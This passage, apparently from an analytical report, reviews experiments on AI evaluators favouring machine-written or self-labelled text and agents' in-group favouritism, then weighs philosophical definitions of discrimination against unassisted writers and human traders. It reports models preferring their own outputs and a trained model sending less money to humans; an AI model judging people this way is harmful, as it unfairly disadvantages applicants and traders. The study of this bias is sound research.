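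Labels that name a particular AI system can also have a large effect on models' choices. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had three models choose the best of three blog posts, one by each model, on ten topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose its own posts 45% of the time without labels, 11% when they carried its own name, and 51% when they carried Claude's. Claude Sonnet 4 chose its own posts 60% of the time when they were labelled correctly but only 18% when they were labelled as Gemini's. The sample is small, but the models seem to be responding to a brand's reputation, and the results show that they do not favour a text simply because it is labelled as an AI's.

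In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues removed the brands and told each judge only that a selection was "your own" or came from "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, by about 0.4 points on average, and it made no difference whether the label was true. The models therefore responded to the label, not to any detectable mark of their own work. No label named a human, so the experiment cannot show whether the models would have favoured "another language model" over a person.

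The label experiments make it less likely that evaluators prefer machine text because they recognise it as machine-written. If they responded to that recognition as they respond to a label, machine-written text should usually fare worse, but in the product and résumé experiments it fared much better. Something in the prose itself must therefore outweigh any such penalty. The argument is not conclusive, because an explicit label may trigger a response that developers trained into the model, while unstated recognition may not. People can also answer differently when a group is named.

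### Beliefs about the other party

An author label concerns a text, but the purchasing agent in the supplier case also deals with a trader, and it might treat a human trader worse than another agent for reasons unrelated to the writing. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested for this with a classic experiment from social psychology. They divided 64 AI agents into two arbitrary groups and had them share out points between pairs of recipients. For each pair, an agent chose one of thirteen splits, in which more for one recipient always meant less for the other, and the middle options were roughly even.

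When both groups consisted of agents, they favoured recipients from their own group, although the groups were meaningless. When the experimenters said that the other group was entirely human, the favouritism disappeared and the agents' choices returned to the middle. This held under three different scales of loss to the losing side. The experiment is the closest match to the supplier case without any prose to judge, since one recipient was an agent and the other supposedly a human, and the agents treated them alike.

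Wang and colleagues think that the agents learned group favouritism from human writing, along with a separate norm of fairness to humans that restrains it. The experiment shows that the favouritism disappeared but cannot confirm their explanation. They also report that the favouritism can persist when agents are unsure whether the other party is human, which may matter for unsigned offers.

Models do not seem to be loyal to each other as a general rule either. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models played a game where each player chooses how much to pay into a common pot. Telling them that they were playing against themselves, rather than "another AI agent", changed their contributions in five or six of nine combinations of instructions, but not always in the same direction. In one version, most models instructed to pursue the common good paid in less when told they were playing against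 themselves, while those instructed to be selfish paid in more.

Training can, however, make a model treat people worse. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of one model on invented articles and reports about how people use AI assistants. Some copies got documents about users who mostly wanted to help others, and some got documents about users who mostly wanted to exploit others. Control copies got documents about users who pursued legitimate goals of their own or simply wanted a task done. The first two groups then played a trust game. The model has ten dollars and sends some to another player, the experimenters triple that amount, and the other player may send some back.

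When the record showed ten fair exchanges, copies trained on the hostile documents sent $7.30 to a partner described as a person but $3.70 to one described as a user of AI assistants. Copies trained on the friendly documents sent about $8.60 to each. When the record showed exploitation, the copies trained on hostile documents sent eight cents to a person and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. A second model showed a smaller gap between person and device.

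So a model can treat a person worse than a machine based only on a description. But Kumar and colleagues had to train that tendency in, and nothing suggests that ordinary purchasing or hiring systems have it to this degree. The tendency also disadvantaged people who use AI, who are favoured in the applicant case.

### What the corrective measures reveal

Xu and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the preference for machine-written résumé summaries, on the theory that models have this preference because they recognise their own output. In the first, they instructed the evaluator to judge only the quality of the content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written it. In the second, the evaluator voted alongside two small models that showed little or no preference. The table gives the bias after controls for quality, where zero means no preference.

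| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Instruction to ignore the source | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Panel vote | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The instruction cut the bias by 17% to 62%, and the vote cut it by 60% to 71%. (The paper's introduction gives 17% to 63% for both together.) Both methods are useful to an employer, but we can learn less about the cause from them than Xu and colleagues suggest.

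The vote says almost nothing about it, because two voters who tossed coins would halve any bias, whatever produced it. GPT-4o chose its own summary about 91% of the time. With two coin-tossers on the panel, that summary wins if GPT-4o votes for it and at least one coin agrees, or if GPT-4o votes against it and both coins overrule it:

0.91 × 0.75 + 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.705

The human summary then wins 29.5% of the time, and the bias falls from 0.82 to 0.41. The real panel did somewhat better, but most of its effect comes from dilution.

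The instruction is more informative. If GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had been marking summaries down for seeming human, and could stop when told to, most of their bias should have disappeared, but about three-quarters or more of it remained. Llama's bias fell much further, which fits the recognition theory better. But the instruction was also to concentrate on content, and a model that did so would give less weight to style whether or not it had recognised which summaries people wrote.

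Such instructions do not always work. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studied a small Llama model that often chose its own news summaries over better ones by GPT-3.5, even when nothing identified the author. Reminding the model of the bias changed none of these choices. Directly adjusting its internal activity reversed up to 97% of them, but one of the two adjustment methods also reversed about nine in ten choices where the model's own summary really was better. That method pushed the model away from its own text in general, so the researchers had not isolated a mechanism that produces only the unjustified preference.

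### A preference for style without hostility to humans

In the product and résumé experiments, authorship could affect the models' choices only through the text itself. The evidence suggests that models probably favour certain features of prose that are more common in machine writing. Telling models that a person wrote a text probably helps that text more often than it harms it.

The unassisted bookkeeper would then lose because of how her letter reads. A colleague who wrote in the favoured style without help would do as well as the applicant with a model, and someone whose model wrote oddly would do badly. A note at the foot of the bookkeeper's letter saying she wrote it herself might even help her, although neither Xu and colleagues nor Pagan and colleagues tested this. A Swedish employer who sorts by name differs because he can learn nothing about the work from a name except through what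 he associates with the group.

This counts against describing the models as hostile to humans, but it does not show that the preference is harmless or that it affects people at random. An evaluator can disadvantage a group without responding to the group's name, as people with an implicit bias do. Where nearly all the prose with the favoured features comes from machines, choosing by style selects almost the same applicants as choosing by authorship would. The definition of discrimination determines whether choosing by such a proxy counts as treating people worse *because of* their group.

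## Competing definitions of discrimination

Whether an evaluator discriminates against the unassisted bookkeeper when it rejects her letter for its style depends partly on the definition of discrimination. Philosophers and economists use several. An employer who refuses to hire women discriminates under all of them, but the evaluator discriminates under only some.

### What most definitions share

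The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Discrimination* begins with a generic definition of discrimination as disadvantaging someone because of a trait they have. Its main example is an employer who fires a woman because he dislikes women. Most philosophers accept a definition like this, but they disagree about what "because of" means, which traits count, and whether someone else must have fared better.

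Andrew Altman's *Discrimination*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replaced with a new version in 2026, requires a relative disadvantage, meaning that people are left worse off than some comparison group. It also restricts the relevant traits to membership of socially salient groups, those whose perceived membership shapes how people treat each other across many areas of life. Race and religion qualify, but toenail length normally does not.

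The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Private Discrimination* (2006), gives a more exact definition, and his later book *Born Free and Equal?* keeps its main elements. X discriminates against Y if:

- X treats Y differently from how X treats, or would treat, Z;
- this is disadvantageous to Y, or X believes it is; and
- the difference is "suitably explained" by Y and Z belonging, or seeming to X to belong, to different socially salient groups.

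Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) drops the restriction to salient groups and defines discrimination as treating people differently in a way connected with ascribing some property to one of them and not to the other. The legal philosopher John Gardner takes a similar view in *Discrimination* (2018), where to discriminate is to treat someone or something differently for the reason that they have, or supposedly have, a certain property. His examples include being Irish, loving golf and being married to a vicar. Even an extra day off can be discriminatory if the employer gave it because of such a property.

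Under all these definitions, someone can be discriminated against without ending up worse off overall. If the woman who was fired finds a better-paid job, her old employer still discriminated against her. Altman's example is Harvard's quota on Jewish students in the early twentieth century. Jewish applicants still had a valuable chance of admission, but a smaller one than Christian applicants. The bookkeeper would likewise have a complaint even if a better firm hired her the following week. The definitions are harder to apply to an applicant who buys access to a model and then gets the job. The evaluator treats him as well as anyone, so his complaint is about the gate tax he had to pay.

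### Is discrimination wrong by definition?

Altman distinguishes a neutral concept of discrimination from a moralised one. In the neutral sense, discrimination is a relative disadvantage based on group membership, and it may or may not be wrong. In the moralised sense, it is wrong by definition, and the victim's group membership must be part of what makes it wrong. An employer who breaks a promise to a Muslim employee has wronged him, but has discriminated in this sense only if the employee's religion is part of what makes the act wrong. The claim that discrimination is wrong is therefore a tautology in the moralised sense but needs an argument in the neutral sense.

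Gardner defends the neutral sense of "discrimination" by comparing the word with "democratic". Nearly everyone uses "democratic" as praise, but someone who thinks democracy has no redeeming features still understands what it means. Eidelson also wants to keep the definition of discrimination separate from the question of whether it is wrong. Philosophers who narrow the definition to cases that seem wrong bring in moral judgements without having to defend them.

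Lippert-Rasmussen takes a position in between, treating discrimination as a "good, but fallible, indicator of moral wrongness". Hellman (2014), reviewing his book *Born Free and Equal?*, doubts that this position is stable. On Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, an employer who rejects Jane because she is a woman discriminates, but one who rejects her because of her freckles does not. Hellman sees no justification for this distinction except a view about what makes discrimination wrong. She suggests that the proper order may be to work out first what is wrong with clear cases, such as racial segregation, and then use the answer to decide which other cases belong with them.

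Ordinary usage leans towards the moralised sense. *Wrongful discrimination* (Willemsen, Degn and colleagues, 2024) found that American writers in the early nineteenth century used "nice" and "careful" discrimination to mean a kind of good judgement. Writers used "unjust" discrimination from the 1860s, but the phrase became rare again after the 1930s, probably because the noun alone by then expressed the blame. In the same study, roughly a thousand English speakers rated whether certain sentences were contradictions, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). A sentence calling a company's policy discriminatory but not morally wrong averaged 6.0, well above similar sentences with "selective" or "preferential".

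Willemsen and colleagues conclude that the neutral use of "discrimination" has disappeared. This is too strong, because the average was only 5.05, almost exactly the midpoint, when the sentence was about someone's behaviour instead of a policy. Still, a scientist who uses the word neutrally should expect many readers to take it as an accusation.

Researchers also disagree about the meaning of "bias". In *AI biases as asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2025) define it as a departure from some standard of symmetry, which makes many biases harmless. For example, hospital records that show more prostate cancer among men than women are biased in this sense but don't need correcting.

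### Taste and statistics

Economists mostly use a neutral definition and ask what causes the unequal treatment. Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) explains it as a taste. An employer who dislikes a group acts as though hiring one of its members cost more than the wage:

perceived cost = w(1 + d)

Here w is the wage and d is the strength of the dislike. If the wage is $20 an hour and d is 0.1, the employer acts as though this worker cost $22 an hour. He will hire her only if her work is worth that much to him or if she accepts a wage of about $18.18.

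An employer with a taste for discrimination loses money by turning away good workers, whom a rival can then hire. Laurito and colleagues mention Becker's conclusion that under perfect competition the effect of biased employers disappears over time, along with later models of less perfect markets in which it can persist. Becker's mechanism depends on unbiased rivals, and there may be hardly any if most companies buy AI evaluators from the same few developers and those evaluators favour the same kind of prose.

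In the early 1970s, Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow showed how employers who disliked nobody could still treat groups unequally. Suppose an employer sees an applicant's test score, y, which measures her ability, q, with some error. The best estimate of her ability combines her score with the average ability of her group, μ:

estimate of q = γy + (1 − γ)μ

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the test is more reliable. For example, two applicants might both score 70 when γ is 0.5. If the average ability is 60 in the first applicant's group and 50 in the second's, the employer estimates their abilities at 65 and 60, and hires the first because others in that applicant's group have higher ability on average.

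The same can happen when the groups are equally able on average. Suppose both averages are 50, but the test is more reliable for one group (γ = 0.8) than for the other (γ = 0.5). Two applicants who score 70, one from each group, then get estimates of 66 and 60. Two who score 30 get estimates of 34 and 40, so the less reliable test harms strong members of the second group and helps weak ones. Arrow added that an employer's low expectations can be self-fulfilling, since members of a group have less reason to pay for training if employers won't give them credit for it.

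Such inferences are often reasonable. Hinsch, in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, calls them a universal way of forming expectations, citing women who expect employers to discriminate because employers have done so before. But many philosophers count accurate statistical discrimination as discrimination. In a case that the current Stanford entry draws from Eidelson, an employer fires a woman of a certain age because he expects her to be absent after a pregnancy. His main aim is to keep the workplace fully staffed, and his forecast may be correct, but he still holds her sex against her. The entry also describes a restaurant owner who will not hire people of a certain race because his racist customers would stop coming. He may be right about the customers, but his refusal still seems discriminatory.

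### Laurito and colleagues' definition

Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination is hard to define, and count only consequential patterns of choice that depend on who the candidate is and on no other "choice-relevant" feature. They are concerned with faulty decision-making, and describe two ways it could occur. The evaluator may simply prefer machine authors even though this does not serve its task, which resembles Becker's taste-based discrimination. Or it may wrongly treat machine prose as evidence of a better product, which resembles statistical discrimination based on a mistaken belief.

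Lippert-Rasmussen makes the same distinction for people. A job seeker who simply does not want a female boss has a discriminatory desire. A job seeker forms his beliefs in a discriminatory way if he sees equally good evidence about two companies but is slower to believe that the one run by women will succeed. The experiments with products cannot show which fault the evaluators have.

The definition suits the experiments because it does not require the evaluator to recognise the author or have a motive. A preference that works entirely through style can therefore meet it. The definition also makes the comparison with human judges crucial.

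But this definition excludes accurate statistical discrimination. Suppose that applicants who use a model are slightly better bookkeepers on average, perhaps because they are more comfortable with software. An evaluator that learned this and marked down unaided letters would be using job-relevant information, so it would not be discriminating under this definition. Yet an applicant who wrote her own letter could lose to a rival who used a model and was no better at bookkeeping. The definition also excludes the employer who worries about pregnancies and the restaurant owner with racist customers.

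Laurito and colleagues expect faulty statistical discrimination to lead to the accurate kind. They warn that the gaps bias creates between groups may become the basis of "statistically valid discrimination". A textile firm that keeps losing orders to AI agents, for example, might have to cut staff and start delivering late. A purchasing agent that then avoided human traders would be acting on an accurate prediction that the original bias had made true.

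The definition covers patterns rather than single acts, so it does not clearly apply to an employer who fires one woman. It also leaves out neutral rules that happen to affect groups unequally. Because it places no limit on what counts as an identity, it would apply to an evaluator that disfavoured green-eyed people, whom Lippert-Rasmussen's definition excludes.

The hardest term to apply in the definition is "choice-relevant". If a bookkeeping job involves writing to clients, writing ability is relevant to the choice between applicants. But an evaluator that took an applicant's machine-written letter as proof of that ability would be making the kind of faulty inference Laurito and colleagues have in mind.

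### Must the comparator be a person?

Lippert-Rasmussen's definition requires a comparator, Z, whom X treats or would treat better. According to Altman, Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that someone accused of discrimination can defend himself by showing that he would have treated anyone else at least as badly. By this definition, a purchasing agent that ignored every offer would not discriminate.

Gardner denies that a comparator has to exist. Suppose Robinson Crusoe refuses to work with Friday, the only other person on the island, because Friday is black. Crusoe discriminates although he favours nobody. For Gardner, asking how Crusoe would have treated a white man only helps to identify Crusoe's reason. Lippert-Rasmussen's formula can also cover this case, because it allows a comparison with how X *would* treat Z.

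Ordinary usage gives the stricter view little support. *What is the folk concept of discrimination?* (Lippert-Rasmussen, Serritzlew and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which people read short descriptions of unequal treatment by ethnicity or gender. To the researchers' surprise, people were more likely to call a situation discriminatory when it included no comparator. The study did not ask about machines, but it weakens the argument that the supplier case fails to count as discrimination merely because no human trader got the order.

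The trait at issue determines what kind of comparator is needed, even if the comparator is imaginary. If the owner of the textile firm complains that the agent rejected him for being human, the comparator has to be non-human, since every human shares that trait. A rule that only people can be comparators would make discrimination against humans as such impossible by definition, at least while humans are the only persons. This would be a poor reason to dismiss his complaint, because the rule would require dismissing it even if the agent openly refused to deal with humans.

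The problem does not arise in the applicant case. The bookkeeper complains that she lost the job because she wrote her application without help, and the man who was hired is an ordinary human comparator. The tool case also has a human comparator.

None of the definitions clearly rules out a machine as comparator. Gardner's covers "someone or something". Lippert-Rasmussen allows X, Y and Z to be individuals, groups or "super-individuals", which presumably include companies. An AI agent is not obviously any of these, but its owner may be. The textile firm could therefore compare itself with the company that runs the winning agent. But then humans own both companies, and the difference is that one sells through an agent. The complaint becomes much like the bookkeeper's and is no longer about discrimination against humanity.

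Altman argues that moral principles determine the right comparison group. When black families in Kansas challenged school segregation, the relevant comparison was with white children there, not with black children in South Africa. He thinks inequality among fellow citizens matters especially because it exposes people to domination. Norwegians may have had even better schools than white Americans, but they could not dominate anyone in Kansas. By this reasoning, the human trader's case for comparing himself with AI agents is stronger if they or their owners compete in his market and can gain power over him. A definition of discrimination cannot determine whether he has a moral claim to be treated as well as they are.

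### When does a stand-in count as the group?

Evaluators seem to respond to style, so the trader and the bookkeeper both have to show that preferring a writing style amounts to a preference about them. The same problem arises when people choose by accent or dress.

Three managers hiring for a call centre each reject a man with a Nigerian accent. The first does not want to employ Nigerians and uses the accent to identify them. The second tests every applicant over a bad telephone line and rejects anyone customers could not understand, including people with strong local accents. The third finds the accent unpleasant and never thinks about where it comes from. The first clearly discriminates against Nigerians. The second applies a requirement of the job, which may still need justifying if it excludes many Nigerians. The third case is the difficult one, and it is the most similar to the evaluator's.

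On Gardner's view, the third manager discriminates directly by accent. Similarly, Gardner says an employer who hires only people over six feet tall discriminates directly by height, and may also discriminate indirectly by sex, because fewer women meet the requirement. By the same reasoning, the evaluator would discriminate directly by style, and any discrimination against humans would be indirect. Eidelson is stricter about what counts as discrimination. According to the publisher's summary of his book, some cases of unequal impact are really direct discrimination, while others may not be discrimination at all. He worries that without this limit almost anything would count, such as a government's failure to spend more on middle schools when poorer children need them most.

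This approach gives clear answers, but it has trouble with implicit bias. A manager may sincerely reject any prejudice against Nigerians while their accent makes him think less of them. Eidelson replies that a person's origin can be among a manager's reasons without the manager noticing. If so, nobody, including the third manager himself, can be sure which kind of manager he is.

A causal definition requires less of the discriminator. The Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics (2017) offers one in which discrimination is disadvantageous differential treatment of two groups, caused in some respect by the properties that distinguish them. The usual test is whether the victim would have fared better without the trait, all else being equal. The third manager discriminates by this test if the applicant would have spoken differently had he not been Nigerian.

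The difficulty is deciding what "everything else" includes. The philosopher Lily Hu, whose argument the current Stanford entry summarises, gives the example of a man who fires a woman because she rejected his advances. If we imagine that he would still have been attracted to her had she been male, then he would still have fired her, and her sex made no difference. If we imagine that he is attracted only to women, then he would not have fired her, and her sex did make a difference. To choose between these assumptions, we must already know whether being fired because of the boss's attraction counts as being fired because of one's sex, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

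The bookkeeper's case has the same structure. If she had used a model and the letter had come out word for word the same, the evaluator would have given it the same score, so writing unaided made no difference. If the model had written in its usual style, she would have got the job, so writing unaided did make a difference. Both descriptions fit the results, so the experiments cannot show which is correct.

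Hu (2024), in *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, asks when an algorithm that uses a correlate of race is deciding on the basis of race. Programmers often remove race from the data, but *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, points out that postcode, income and arrest record can stand in for it, and that it is not obvious which variables count as proxies. Hu thinks that attempts to settle the question by sorting the causal effects of race fail. She recommends a constructivist theory, which holds that race is not a natural property that exists apart from society. If social practices help to make up a race, some correlates are part of what it is to belong to that race in a given society. An algorithm that uses them may be deciding on the basis of race even if its data does not include race.

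Her argument also challenges a common reading of correspondence tests. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with discriminatory treatment by race. An employer who reads the name "Ali Hassan" may perceive a set of social facts and associations that no experimenter can vary one at a time.

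Dress illustrates the constructivist approach. A Muslim woman can take off her headscarf, and some women who are not Muslim wear one, so the headscarf is neither fixed nor a perfect sign of being Muslim. But for many women, wearing it is part of practising their religion, and an employer who refuses to hire them because of it is rejecting them for practising their religion. By contrast, wearing trainers is not part of being poor, even if poorer applicants wore them to interviews more often. The extent to which a trait is part of being a member of a group is therefore a better guide to whether it stands for that group than whether someone can change it.

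The supplier case is weak by this standard, because the trader would remain fully human if a model wrote his offers. The applicant case is stronger, since an unaided style comes directly from the lack of assistance that defines the applicant. Even so, some people write smooth, conventional prose without help, and a model can write plainly if told to. In the tool case, the style belongs to the software and reveals little about its user beyond what they could afford or chose to use.

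Some philosophers think a close enough correlation with a protected trait is sufficient for discrimination. If every woman were under five foot ten and every man over it, a height rule would exclude exactly the people that a ban on women would. *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* (Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen, 2025) argues that some cases of algorithmic discrimination and implicit bias belong to a third category, "non-direct" discrimination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) argues that some algorithmic decisions may count as direct discrimination under EU law. Machine style is a much less exact proxy for machine authorship than height is for sex in this example, so the third category fits AI evaluators only loosely.

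The reason people accept a rule may also matter more than how closely its results track group membership. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a world where no man lives beyond seventy and no woman dies before a thousand. Doctors who can save only one patient choose whoever has lived the fewest years, and so always save the man. They do not discriminate by sex, because they would apply the same rule to two men. But if people believed in the rule only because men held power over women, he thinks following it would be discrimination, even if the rule happened to be just.

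This gives the supplier case a more promising argument than the correlation does. If evaluators favour other models' prose because similar training makes it predictable to them, the human trader fails a standard that reflects how the favoured side writes. He would then lose because models write and judge alike, much as the women lose because of men's power. If evaluators instead favour machine prose because it keeps closer to the buyer's requirements, the trader has lost under a standard of relevance that a careful human could also meet.

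### The definitions applied

The verdicts below assume that evaluators respond to style rather than to beliefs about authorship, and that a model can treat someone worse in the required sense. Whether humans or unaided writers form a socially salient group is a separate dispute, so the table states it as a condition.

| Definition | Supplier case | Applicant case | Tool case | Deciding condition |
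|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Only if humans are a salient group and AI agents a proper comparison group | Only if unaided writers are a salient group | Probably not | Salient group; the moralised version also requires a wrong |
| Lippert-Rasmussen | Only if humans are a salient group and an AI agent can be Z | Only if unaided writers are a salient group | Probably not | Group membership explains the treatment |
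| Eidelson | By style, not against humans | By style, not against unaided writers | By style, not against the model's users | Which property the evaluator ascribes |
| Gardner | Directly by style; at most indirectly against humans | Directly by style; at most indirectly against unaided writers | Directly by style; at most indirectly against the model's users | Which property is the reason |
| Causal (Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics) | Yes, if AI agents can be one of the two groups and style varies with authorship | Yes, if style varies with authorship | Yes, if style varies with the model | What the test holds constant |
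| Taste-based (Becker) | No, unless the taste is for machine sellers as such | No, unless the taste is for assisted applicants as such | No, unless the taste is for one model's users as such | What the taste is for |
| Statistical (Phelps, Arrow) | No, unless the agent infers quality from authorship | No, unless the evaluator infers ability from the use of a model | No, unless the evaluator infers ability from the model used | Whether membership serves as evidence |
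| Laurito and colleagues | Yes, if style says nothing about the goods | Yes, if style says nothing about ability | Yes, if the choice of model counts as identity and says nothing about ability | Whether style is relevant to the choice |

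## Whether humans are a group that can be discriminated against

For Altman and Lippert-Rasmussen, an evaluator that favours machine prose discriminates against humans only if humans are a socially salient group. Their examples are groups of people, such as women or Muslims, in societies where every employer and trader is a person. Humanity as a whole and "people who write their own letters" are both odd candidates for such a group, for different reasons.

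### Why the group has to matter socially

Lippert-Rasmussen treats social salience, which is how much perceived membership of a group affects the way people deal with each other, as a matter of degree. A group can be salient because membership matters somewhat in nearly every area of life, or because it matters a great deal in fewer areas. Membership need not be visible for the group to be salient. Gay people in a homophobic society may hide their sexuality so well that it rarely affects how others treat them, but being perceived as gay would greatly affect that treatment.

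He notes that nearly all groups that complain of discrimination are salient in this sense, and that the word "discrimination" seems out of place when the group is not. Ferracioli's review of *Born Free and Equal?* quotes a case from the book. An admissions officer at an elite university likes people from Omaha who did well at school sports and live in a place with an "s" in its name, so he admits Yvonne rather than Zack. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks this is unjust but not discrimination. It would have been discrimination if the officer had chosen Yvonne because she was white and Zack was black.

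An employer who prefers green-eyed applicants is a similar case. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that this whim can reflect a character as corrupt as a racist's. But a rejected applicant with brown eyes can find another employer who doesn't care about eye colour. If she learns why she was rejected, she will conclude that the employer was eccentric, and she will probably keep her self-respect.

The condition also separates discrimination from nepotism. An employer who hires only his relatives treats everyone else worse, but nobody recognises "people outside his family" as a group. Lippert-Rasmussen adds that this depends on the society. If a few large clans made up the whole population, family membership might be highly salient, and hiring by family could be discrimination.

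A model that favoured only prose from its own family of models would resemble an employer who favours relatives, since the people it disadvantaged would have little in common with one another.

Groups can also become salient over time. Lippert-Rasmussen says that insurers who charge people more because of their genes do not discriminate, since those people are not a salient group, "at least not presently". Similarly, even if humans are not a salient group now, they might become one.

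### Objections to the condition

Eidelson's definition does not require the group to be salient, and Ferracioli supports this broader view with an example. The head of a hiring committee feels uncomfortable around people with attached ear lobes, so they turn down the slightly better candidate, who has them. Ferracioli thinks this candidate has suffered discrimination, although people with attached ear lobes are not a salient group. A guest on the philosophy podcast Elucidations says the same about a customer whom a shopkeeper throws out because of his hat.

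Frej Klem Thomsen makes a fuller case in *But Some Groups Are More Equal Than Others* (2013). He asks why dismissing someone for having three syllables in her first name should be any less serious, other things being equal, than dismissing her for being black. The fact that people cannot change their race does not explain the difference. They cannot change their year of birth either, yet nobody thinks of those born in odd-numbered years as a protected group. People can also change their religion, which everyone counts as a protected trait.

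Thomsen thinks the best argument for limiting discrimination to salient groups is that their members suffer additional harms. Each rejection adds to the burdens of people who already carry many, and people who expect rejection lose the motivation to develop their talents. He agrees that this makes some discrimination worse, but it does not show that similar treatment of other people isn't discrimination. That would require a threshold of harm that only acts against salient groups could cross. Yet a very vulnerable person might be hurt more by an employer's public contempt for her name than a confident member of a minority is by one more rejection.

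The philosopher Paul Woodruff compared discrimination to walking on grass, which does harm only if enough people do it. Thomsen replies that every walker does a little damage. It would be strange if one more walker turned all the earlier walks into a different kind of act.

Lippert-Rasmussen concedes much of this. He compares racial discrimination against Danes of Arab descent with one person's private prejudice against anyone with an ancestor from Inverness, and finds it very hard to see how salience in itself could make a moral difference. He keeps the salience condition because hatred and serious harm usually accompany salience, and because it fits how people use the word "discrimination". Thomsen is unsure whether a condition with this modest purpose is worth having. They therefore disagree mostly about what to call discrimination, since both would condemn a serious injustice against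 people who formed no salient group.

AI evaluators weaken the case for the condition, even in its modest form. The argument from additional harms assumes that only salient groups meet the same treatment again and again. Thomsen mentions in a footnote that, in theory, many people could happen to act on the same trivial trait at once, but he agrees to set this aside as unrealistic. It is more realistic now that thousands of employers can use the same few models. Suppose the most popular evaluators all marked down applicants whose first names began with F. Nobody would think of these applicants as a group, or even know about the pattern, yet an applicant named Fiona would struggle to get an interview anywhere. Unlike the brown-eyed applicant, she could not count on the next employer to ignore the trait.

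A defender of the salience condition can say that Fiona suffers an injustice that is as bad as discrimination but should be called something else. But then salience no longer identifies the cases where harm accumulates, which was the main practical reason for requiring it. In the product experiments, all five evaluators preferred GPT-4's descriptions, which suggests that unassisted people could be in Fiona's position.

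### Humans in a market with machines

Being human already matters a great deal, since only humans can vote or marry. But it has rarely distinguished one participant in a market from another, because all of them were human. An employer could prefer men to women, but had no non-human applicants to choose from.

Being perceived as human has begun to matter online, where many websites ask visitors to prove that they are human before letting them in. So far this mostly works in humans' favour. Wang and colleagues also found that AI agents divided into groups stopped favouring their own group when they believed the other group was human.

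In a hypothetical town, people run fifty shops and AI agents run the other fifty. The agents buy their stock mainly from each other because they prefer the way other agents write their offers. They never consider whether a seller is human. The human shopkeepers are losing business, but "human" is not yet a salient category in Lippert-Rasmussen's sense, because nobody's perception of who is human has any effect.

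Then the townspeople notice that shops with human managers lose more orders. The bank starts asking who runs a shop before it lends, and landlords ask the same question. Some human shopkeepers put up signs saying "Run by people", while others have a model write their offers and keep quiet about it. Being perceived as human now affects credit, rent and sales, so the condition is probably met. The agents' behaviour has not changed, and the group became salient because of how people responded to the effects.

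Laurito and colleagues describe some of the same steps. They expect lost sales and lower pay to limit humans' access to capital, and think agents' preference for dealing with one another could produce segregated business networks. They cite economic research on how discrimination in one institution can reinforce disadvantages in others. If disadvantages spread this way, a preference in one market would affect many areas of life.

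Several signs would show that this was happening:

- Buyers and lenders ask early on whether they are dealing with a human, and offer different terms depending on the answer.
- The difference carries over from trade into other areas, such as housing or insurance.
- People try to pass as agents, or have their agents pass as people.
- Human traders begin to describe themselves as human traders, and organise on that basis.

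The agents' position matters more than their number. If agents ran only five businesses but those were the town's wholesalers, every shopkeeper would have to deal with them, whereas most residents might never care who was human if agents ran fifty shops that sold only phone cases.

The models themselves could also start to sort by group. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models each produce 2,000 sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". For the models that simply continued those words, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". Models further trained to follow instructions or suit users' preferences generally showed smaller differences.

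The researchers then trained some older models on social media posts by US Republicans and Democrats. For these models, the 93% figure was 86% before this training and 361% after it. The figure for negative sentences rose from 83% to 550%. When the researchers trained one small model on the same posts without the positive "we" sentences and negative "they" sentences, its bias stayed close to the original level or fell below it. None of these sentences set humans against AI, so the study is not evidence of hostility to humans. It does suggest how that hostility could arise if future models learned from large amounts of text in which humans and AI agents appear as rival camps.

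### Universal and dominant groups

Some would object that a group containing everyone cannot suffer discrimination. Altman says in the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that a state that denies everybody the vote wrongs its people but does not discriminate against them. The state discriminates only if it denies the vote to some salient group of adults. On this view, if every trader is human, a buyer who is rude to all traders does not discriminate against humans.

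But whether a group is universal depends on who else is present. Everyone on a remote island is an islander until tourists arrive. If a new hotel then serves only tourists, the islanders have an obvious complaint, even though "islander" used to include everybody. Likewise, all the sellers in the imaginary town were once human, and now half are. So the objection fails in the supplier case, provided an AI agent can be a comparator. It doesn't apply to the applicant case, because some applicants use a model and others don't.

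A related objection is that humans are the dominant group, since they own the agents, write the laws and can switch the agents off. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view that people can discriminate only against disadvantaged groups, such as those that are among the worst off or have a history of mistreatment. Humans as such do not seem to qualify. The salience view has no such restriction. A nursery that turns a man away because he is a man discriminates against him, even if men are better off overall.

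The restriction to disadvantaged groups also has problems. The entry points out that low intelligence is associated with poverty, yet few people would say that a university discriminates when it selects students by ability. A group's power also does little for members who don't share in it. The owner of the textile firm, for example, gains nothing from the fact that another human owns the agent that took his order.

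After years of lost orders and expensive credit, the town's human shopkeepers might even count as a disadvantaged group. But the agents' owners, who are also human, would have grown rich, so the group with the complaint would be human traders rather than humans as a class.

### Unassisted people

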